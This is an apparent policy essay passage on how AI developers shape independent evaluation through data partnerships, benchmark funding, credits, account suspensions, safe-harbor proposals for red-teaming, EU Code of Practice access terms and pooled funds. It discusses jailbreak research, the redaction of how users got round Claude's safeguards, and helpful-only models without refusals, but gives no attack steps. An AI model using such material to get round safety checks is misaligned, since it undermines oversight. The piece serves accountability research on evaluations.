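Two of the academics, González-Bailón and Lazer, defended the project in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), a reply to an article Freiling co-wrote. They agree that companies have too much power over data access. But they strongly reject the charges that they let Meta control how they coded their variables and that the research was part of an effort to absolve platforms of responsibility. The critics replied that relying on a platform's own classifiers and categories makes findings hard to replicate, and that reviewers can't judge this if researchers don't disclose it.

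Both sides could be right, because the academics may have chosen every variable and still had to build some of them from Meta's categories. Michael Wagner saw no sign that they skewed their conclusions. But other researchers can't settle the argument by repeating the experiments, because they would need Meta's cooperation.

### Anthropic's 2026 pilot

In 2026, Anthropic ran a smaller partnership of this kind, a pilot that gave three outside groups data about how people use Claude. It wasn't a program for evaluators, since the groups did not get access to models for testing. The pilot is useful here because Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes its terms in detail.

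Anthropic chose a lab at Stanford University, a lab at the University of Oxford, and METR. It wanted expertise it lacked, and it picked groups it already had relationships with and trusted to handle the problems of a pilot. That is sensible for a first attempt, but it means Anthropic had a good idea of whom it was letting in. The partners wrote their own research questions. Anthropic helped with technical details and checked the proposals for legal risk, and it says it did not steer the partners toward flattering results.

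Anthropic had Claude read a sample of Claude users' conversations and answer the researchers' questions about each one, such as whether the assistant had pushed back on the user. Anthropic's software, Anthropic Insights, then grouped similar answers into clusters, and Claude wrote a description of each cluster. The partners received the descriptions and the counts, but none of them saw any user's conversation.

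The partners were therefore studying Claude partly through Claude's own account of its behavior. Anthropic warned them that Claude's descriptions sometimes give the worst interpretation and overstate safety problems, and that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if asked for one. These errors would make Claude look worse, so they don't suggest a bias in Anthropic's favor. But the partners couldn't read the conversations to find out how common the errors were. Critics made a similar complaint about Meta's classifiers. The partners could check the method only on WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations, where Anthropic let them test their questions. Anthropic paid for all the runs and gave the partners API credits for this step when they needed them.

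Anthropic's staff read every cluster before releasing it, and redacted or removed some:

| Partner | Sample | Share of clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | About 250,000 conversations from Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

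The Oxford figures leave out one question that Anthropic removed entirely, because it suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading answers.

The percentages are small, but some studies could lose far more than the average. When a cluster described misuse, Anthropic kept what users had attempted but removed how they got around Claude's safeguards. A study of how people defeat the safeguards could therefore lose most of its data, while a study of how people use Claude for homework would lose very little. Anthropic has a good reason for the rule, since the descriptions could help others get around the safeguards, but it affects the subject that many safety evaluators care about most.

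The agreements let Anthropic review the partners' work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The partners could publish findings inconvenient for the company. They had about 60 days to analyze the data before sharing a first write-up, and Anthropic then asked for some corrections to their description of its software. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team had the final say on which data to release. The company also published the same data the partners received, so other researchers can reanalyze it, but they can't recover what Anthropic removed.

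Anthropic also let outsiders test one of its own claims. It gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available if needed, to try to identify users from the released clusters. The researchers couldn't identify anyone.

Confidential information is the easiest of the four grounds for review to apply too broadly. Anthropic also cited it for its much heavier redactions to METR's November assessment. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, although both had publicly promised them editorial independence the month before. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks. Another person told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with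 what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. The second measure would make leaks less likely, but would also make it harder for an evaluator to compare companies. These were proposals in a negotiation, so the final terms may differ.

METR published its harsh review of Anthropic's February risk report in May, during the pilot, so fear of losing access did not stop it from criticizing the report publicly in that case.

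### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI created FrontierMath in 2024 to test AI models on very hard math problems. It approached several possible funders, then accepted a commission from OpenAI for 300 problems. OpenAI later announced its own model's score on the benchmark.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the benchmark's problems and can see them and their solutions, except the solutions to a 50-problem holdout set. Epoch AI can test any company's models on the benchmark and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

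Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had funded its benchmark. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Readers of the first announcement therefore weren't told that a company with models to promote had paid for the test.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know either. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, wrote in a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an online post that criticized the secrecy, that the contract had prevented disclosure. But Epoch AI later stated that the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both statements can be true if the contract required only OpenAI's name to be kept secret. In that case, Epoch AI could have told all the mathematicians that the sponsor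 was an AI company, which mattered most to anyone unwilling to work for one, but it didn't do so consistently. It has accepted that it should have been more systematic and transparent.

OpenAI's access to the problems was also a concern. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on them, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had not yet answered Fortune's question about whether it had used its access when training o3. A developer could keep such a promise and still use the problems in other ways, for example to choose between versions of a model, though there is no public evidence that OpenAI did this. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but wrote in a comment quoted by The Decoder that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had run its own test on the holdout set, which it was still developing.

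The holdout is also a fairly weak check. If a model solves about half of the problems, chance alone could easily make its score on the 50 withheld problems differ by 15 percentage points from its score on the other 250. A real difference would have to be about 22 points for Epoch AI to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The holdout could reveal that a model had memorized the answers, but probably not that it had gained a few points from OpenAI's access. Besiroglu had described the set as unseen by OpenAI, but Epoch AI later explained that OpenAI would receive the problems, though not the solutions.

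Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. The new policy was immediately relevant because OpenAI commissioned a further set of harder problems. Disclosure lets readers decide how much to trust a score, but it doesn't change who owns the problems or who can see the answers.

A developer can also influence a test that it didn't fund. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that Meta submitted a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LM Arena, a public leaderboard. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it differed substantially from the one the public could download. The leaderboard may have measured the submitted version correctly, but it didn't measure the public one.

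### Evidence from drugs, food and social media

These cases show how influence can work, but not how much it changes results on average. Researchers in other fields have tried to measure that by comparing industry-funded studies with independent ones. Heiss and Freiling report that in reviews of drug and tobacco research, the funded studies tend to favor the industry. They also cite a review of research on sugary drinks, in which most industry-sponsored studies found no effect on weight or diabetes and nearly all the independent studies found one. They give the direction of the effect in drug research but not its size, so readers can't tell from their account how far to discount a sponsored result.

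Small gifts and financial ties can reportedly introduce bias, even in randomized trials. One explanation is that recipients feel obliged to return the favor and do so without noticing. If so, even a $1,000 grant could bias research.

The results from medicine might not carry over to AI evaluations. A company that sponsors a drug trial often pays for the whole study and may help design it, while a developer that gives out API credits usually covers one expense and leaves the design to the researcher. Evaluators can also combine credits from competing companies, as IrokoBench did with OpenAI and Google, so any debt they feel to one company may be offset by their debt to the other when they rank the models.

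Evaluations are also far easier to repeat than drug trials. Anyone with a few thousand dollars can rerun a published test on a public model, so an evaluator who shades the results risks exposure. But this is true only while the model is on sale. Nobody outside the company can repeat a test of an unreleased model. Such tests are more like social media research, where, as Heiss and Freiling point out, companies have exclusive control of the data. Drug researchers can often collect their own data.

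A favorable result also means something different for an AI developer than for a drug company. A drug company wants its drug to work. An AI developer wants high scores on math and coding tests, but low scores on a test of whether its model can help someone build a weapon. A study that combined both kinds of test could find no average bias even if developers' support had distorted the results of both.

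The closest measurement for the choice of research questions again comes from social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Readers could have identified such a tie from the article in only 20%.

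Authors with these ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms work. We would expect this pattern if companies preferred to fund studies of their users' mistakes over studies of their products. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't show that the money caused the pattern. Companies may have supported people who were already interested in misinformation, or researchers who study how platforms work may have been less willing to collaborate.

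The support was also concentrated, with the top 10% of authors accounting for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. These figures may understate company support. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs and found that public records had captured only 14% of the years in which companies had funded the editors.

### The missing comparison

No one appears to have done a similar study comparing AI evaluations that had a developer's support with those that didn't. The nearest finding, cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, is that outside evaluators often report substantially lower scores than developers do for their own models, partly because developers use unusual prompting methods. That research compares developers with outsiders, so it doesn't show whether outsiders with free credits are more lenient than those who pay.

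Nobody knows whether supported evaluations make a developer's models look better, or by how much. It is also unknown whether researchers choose safer topics with credits than they would with cash, and how many have abandoned a project because they feared losing their account. The three African benchmark papers are not enough to answer these questions, because they provide no evidence about studies that researchers never started.

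Poor disclosure makes the comparison difficult. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) graded 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, scoring how fully they disclosed various facts on a scale from 0 to 2. Disclosure of how the evaluators were chosen and paid averaged 0.15, the lowest of any category. The only three reports that scored above zero in this category came from companies describing their own models. All seven reports by outside evaluators, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, scored zero. The scores don't measure the quality of the tests, and the reports date from 2023 to early 2025. METR has since disclosed much more about its arrangements.

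Some authors do publish the necessary facts. *IBIB* (2026), a comparison of eleven commercial AI systems, reports that its computing cost $245.99 and that no provider gave it research credits, discounts, free use or early access. It also checked the providers' terms for explicit bans on publishing such comparisons and found only one possible ban, at a company it calls Provider P. Iterate.ai, which employs the researchers and sells AI systems to businesses, paid for the study, so a study without credits can still have a commercial interest behind it.

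If every evaluation included a statement like this, someone could compare the results of supported and unsupported studies of the same model. The comparison would be imperfect, because researchers who apply for a developer's credits may already have had a higher opinion of its models.

Researchers could use OpenAI's lottery for ChatGPT for Academic Researchers to test whether free access affects what people publish, because winners and losers should have held similar opinions of the company beforehand. If the winners then published more favorable studies of OpenAI's models than the losers did, the free subscription would be the likely cause. Few of the winners evaluate AI professionally, so the effect on evaluators would be harder to measure. Outside researchers would also need OpenAI's permission to use its list of applicants.

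## Ways to take the choice of researchers away from the developer

Developers mostly decide who gets free use of their models and whose accounts to close. Critics have proposed a safe harbor to protect people who test a model without the developer's approval, and a pooled fund that companies would pay into but someone else would use to choose the evaluators. Under a European Union code, developers promise to give outside evaluators free access.

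### A promise not to sue or suspend

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes two commitments for developers. The legal one is not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's vulnerability disclosure policy (its rules on how to report a flaw and when to publish it). The main concern is lawsuits under two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets around technical protections on copyrighted works. The developer would declare the research authorized and waive any terms that forbid it. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details of the flaws confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

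Under the technical commitment, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers, offer a transparent appeal to anyone whose account it suspended, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. It also couldn't restrict a project on the grounds that the results might hurt the company.

Neither commitment pays for testing, so researchers would still need credits or cash, but they would be less likely to lose them halfway through a study. Longpre and colleagues report that suspensions without refunds quickly cost researchers hundreds of dollars.

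### The evidence of suspensions

Longpre and colleagues write that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They describe only one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation.

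The evidence that fear has stopped research is weaker, since it comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. The authors describe researchers who wait to see what happens to others first, or who show their findings only to close contacts. They also suspect that some people study harmless attacks because dangerous ones might get them banned. Their sample could understate the problem, they note, because it leaves out anyone who gave up before starting. But the authors also want the policies changed, and they acknowledge that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. On lawsuits, their closest example from AI is OpenAI's allegation, in its dispute with *The New York Times*, that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

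In a talk on the proposal *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre mentioned another fear, that researchers who upset a company could lose the chance to work there later. A safe harbor can't do much about that, because a company doesn't have to explain why it didn't hire someone.

### Letting universities vouch for researchers

Criminals might call themselves researchers. The legal promise depends on people's conduct, which is judged afterward, so someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud would have broken the rules and lost the protection. That doesn't help much with accounts, because a developer has to decide whether to suspend one when it can see only the prompts.

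Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. In the first, developers give API keys to universities, nonprofits or a public body such as NAIRR, which decide which researchers may use them. Each organization is responsible for any misuse that the developer traces to its keys. The University of Michigan already acts as a trusted intermediary for research on Meta's user data.

The second is preregistration, which would work roughly like this:

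1. Before starting, the researcher files a form with the account's API key, the institution, the timeline and the forbidden topics that the tests will touch on.
2. If the developer's systems flag the account, its staff check whether they recognize the institution, whether the prompts fit the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules.
3. If the account passes but the staff are still worried, they can suspend it and contact the institution with their reasons.
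4. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who would have a fixed time to decide, such as 30 days.

This would solve much of the red-teamer's problem with Anthropic's violation rate thresholds, because Anthropic's staff would know in advance why nearly every prompt broke the rules. An impostor would have to fool a university as well as the developer. A dishonest student, or someone who stole a registered researcher's account, could still do some damage before anyone noticed. Longpre and colleagues think the benefits outweigh such risks but admit that the question needs more empirical work.

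The institutions could become a bottleneck. A university that has to answer for misuse may refuse to vouch for the riskiest studies, and people without an institution would again have nobody to vouch for them. Developers could also accept only a few friendly institutions. To prevent this, Longpre and colleagues want NAIRR to help choose the institutions and suggest including Masakhane, the network behind the three African language benchmarks. NAIRR doesn't appear to have taken on this role.

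### What companies have adopted

OpenAI acted first. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reports that the company extended its existing safe harbor from security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the proposal in early 2024. Longpre and colleagues thought this still left some doubt about which activities were protected. That doubt has grown because OpenAI's November 2026 usage policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing".

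In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

The most substantial step since then is a standard safe harbor for AI research that any company can adopt. HackerOne (2026), which runs programs in which businesses pay outsiders to find security flaws, launched it on January 20. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, adopters promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if a third party does. CyberScoop named no AI developer that had signed up, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programs.

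The HackerOne promise covers only the adopter's own systems. Under HackerOne's standard text, the adopter can't authorize research on third-party AI systems. A bank whose chatbot runs on Claude could therefore invite people to attack the chatbot, but it couldn't protect them if Anthropic objected.

Anthropic's disclosure policy lets researchers do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. That makes sense for a security hole, since one successful break-in is enough to prove it exists, but an evaluator measuring how often a jailbreak works may need hundreds of attempts.

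So far, companies have adopted parts of the legal promise and very little of the technical one. The technical promise probably matters more to most evaluators, because they are much more likely to lose an account than to face a lawsuit. Companies also can't promise immunity from criminal charges. The US Department of Justice has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

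### Free access under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. A voluntary code, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. The experts who led the drafting said in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

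The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) contains separate promises for testing after and before a model's release. After release, signatories will give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version on the market;
- its chains of thought, meaning the reasoning it writes out before answering, if they are available;
- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that hasn't learned to refuse requests.

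The last item could make a big difference. With such a version of o3-mini, Arrieta and colleagues might have learned how the model itself would have answered the prompts that OpenAI's filter rejected.

Companies must publish their criteria for assessing applications for this access. They also promise not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission and not to retaliate, legally or technically, over tests or publications. In exchange, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases.

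This small safe harbor has both the legal and the technical part, but it seems to protect only evaluators who receive access under the code. A researcher with ordinary API credits who exceeds Anthropic's thresholds probably can't invoke it, even though Anthropic has signed the code. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* asks for "robust safe harbor provisions" in future versions.

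Before release, signatories will also have outside evaluators test the model. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience with model evaluations, proper information security, and a willingness to protect confidential information. For evaluation teams in general, the code suggests a PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work as signs of expertise. A good university group could meet these conditions, though security might be its weak point.

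The pre-release rules are more specific about resources. They call for at least 20 business days for most evaluations and a computing budget that allows long runs, parallel runs and repeats. A $1,000 grant would fall short of that budget for most agent tests. For free access after release, the code requires only that it be "adequate", so a company could try to argue that a small grant is enough.

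A company can skip outside evaluators if its model is no riskier than one already accepted as safe, or if it searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The developer still chooses its evaluators under this code, but it has to justify the choice. Before releasing a model, each company must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, explaining why it picked its evaluators or why it had none.

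### How much access is "appropriate"

The code often says "adequate" or "appropriate" without giving a measure. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues tried to fill the gap with three levels, which they match to standards that the code mentions:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Matching standard | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
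| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access. Evaluators can see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next token, but can't retrain it. By this classification, all the free access the code promises after release is black-box, including access to the helpful-only version. The code mentions deeper access only in its pre-release rules, and only "as appropriate".

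The main argument against going further is the risk of leaks. An evaluator can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and one who works for several companies might accidentally carry secrets between them. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything the evaluator opens, and reading rooms for sensitive documents. Evaluators could also run deeper tests through a special API without holding the parameters.

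These measures seem good enough for most university projects, which could do useful work at AL1. However, the measures take staff time, and some of the more advanced tools are still awkward to use. Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks because companies often accept outside assessments voluntarily. This argument isn't very convincing, because companies volunteer for the assessments they are comfortable with.

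### The code in practice

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Most of the smaller signatories probably don't make models advanced enough for the safety chapter, so they don't have to give anyone free access. Small companies that do fall under it can ask the AI Office for support or resources.

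Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation, and no Chinese developer has signed. Developers that haven't signed must still obey the AI Act if they offer models in Europe, but they can show compliance in other ways. The missing signatures matter less for developers of open-weight models.

There is little evidence that the promise of free access has changed much for ordinary researchers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's credit programs give some of them free use of public models, but neither offers a version without safeguards. No university group seems to have reported getting one under the code. At least one round of pre-release testing also fell short of the suggested timetable. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in autumn 2025.

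That was before the Commission could enforce the rules. Its powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls began on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Four months is too short a time to judge those powers. As a simple early test, the Commission could ask each signatory for its published criteria and the number of evaluators it has accepted.

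### A fund that companies pay into but don't control

The code leaves developers in charge of both the funding and the choice of researchers. A pooled fund would separate the two. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this would be $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them.

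Even the low end, $10 million, would pay for 500 evaluations at $20,000 each, not counting salaries. The companies would get part of the money back, because the evaluators would spend it on their APIs. A percentage also keeps the burden on small developers low, since one that spent $100 million would owe $50,000.

Companies could refuse to pay, or stop when they disliked the results, so Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes payment compulsory. They compare two precedents, Meta's Oversight Board and the US Food and Drug Administration. Meta put $130 million into a trust to run the board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta can't take that money back, but the board depends on the company for more. Since 1992, drug companies have had to pay fees that fund the agency's review of their products, and they can't choose a friendlier reviewer.

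In the version Kalkar and colleagues describe, evaluators bid for each job by submitting a plan that states the question, the methods and the access they need. A committee first rules out bidders who lack the skills or security, and only then compares prices. The fund pays when the evaluator reaches agreed milestones, whatever the findings. A company can object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it can't pick a replacement.

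To test unreleased models, this fund would need legal powers as well as money. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitrator who would make binding decisions when a company refuses a request. The company could offer an alternative first, as social media platforms can under the EU's Digital Services Act. If it still withheld something important, the evaluator could report that there wasn't enough evidence to reach a conclusion, so at least the company couldn't pass by withholding information.

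The design suits official checks better than open-ended research, because bidders answer questions that someone else has set. A researcher with an original idea would have to rely on the one budget line, out of the fund's five, that offers open grants for new methods and newcomers. Kalkar and colleagues don't say how much of the fund should go to that line. All four authors belong to an evaluation foundation, so they have a professional interest in a bigger market for evaluators, though this doesn't weaken the drug-fee comparison.

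### The AI Safety Fund and philanthropic grants

The closest existing example is the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. It combines company and philanthropic money, and Koivula and Tlaie write that an outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. They suggest expanding it into the larger fund they propose. That would be quick, but the fund would begin inside the companies' own association, and contributions would be voluntary.

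A shortage of evaluators might limit a large fund more than a shortage of money. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that few organizations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that technical standards are lacking. The forum's members have an interest in saying so, since it helps justify their short lists of partners. But if the claim is even partly true, the fund would have to spend some of its money on training evaluators.

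Foundations already choose some of the researchers who get support, without any law requiring it. The $71 million committed to METR is more than the high-end contribution that Koivula and Tlaie expect from a single company, and a Lacuna Fund grant went to the IrokoBench team. A foundation can support a study that no developer would welcome. But Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropy unpredictable and too small to sustain the whole field. Few groups have METR's reputation, so its success doesn't refute this.

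Cash doesn't exempt anyone from a developer's usage policy, so for jailbreak studies it would need a safe harbor alongside it.

### Who controls the new gatekeeper

Each of these plans gives power to a new body, which companies could then try to influence. Kalkar and colleagues worry about this because the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps with developers' staff. The two groups often share friends, professional networks and views about which risks matter. A committee drawn from this pool could be financially independent and still fund the research that developers would have chosen.

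The proposed safeguards are fixed terms, published rules, rotation among evaluators, annual audits, and a ban on companies or evaluators governing the fund. These should prevent crude favoritism, but they would do less about opinions shared by the people who choose the researchers. Having several funders with different views may be a better remedy for that. If a public fund, two foundations and a developer's own program all accept applications, a researcher rejected by one can try the others.

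Governments can also steer a public body that decides who qualifies, as NAIRR's changing priorities show. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that such a body might do better outside government, where elections and salary caps would affect it less.

### American audit laws

No US law has created a pooled fund, but several measures from 2026 would require outside assessments or license the people who carry them out. Kalkar and colleagues list the position as of October:

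| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Law | Lets the state approve verification organizations, but no developer has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Law | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law | Starts a voluntary pilot with up to five verification organizations |
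| Great American AI Act | Federal draft | Would have government-licensed organizations audit frontier models twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act (as introduced in July) | Federal bill | Would require assessments every six months by organizations licensed through the Commerce Department |

The Illinois law is the only one in force that requires developers to accept an outside assessment. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer, but Kalkar and colleagues found no authority in the law that approves them, so the developer will presumably hire them. The law also covers only catastrophic risks, so it won't help a team that wants to know whether a model gives bad medical advice in Hausa.
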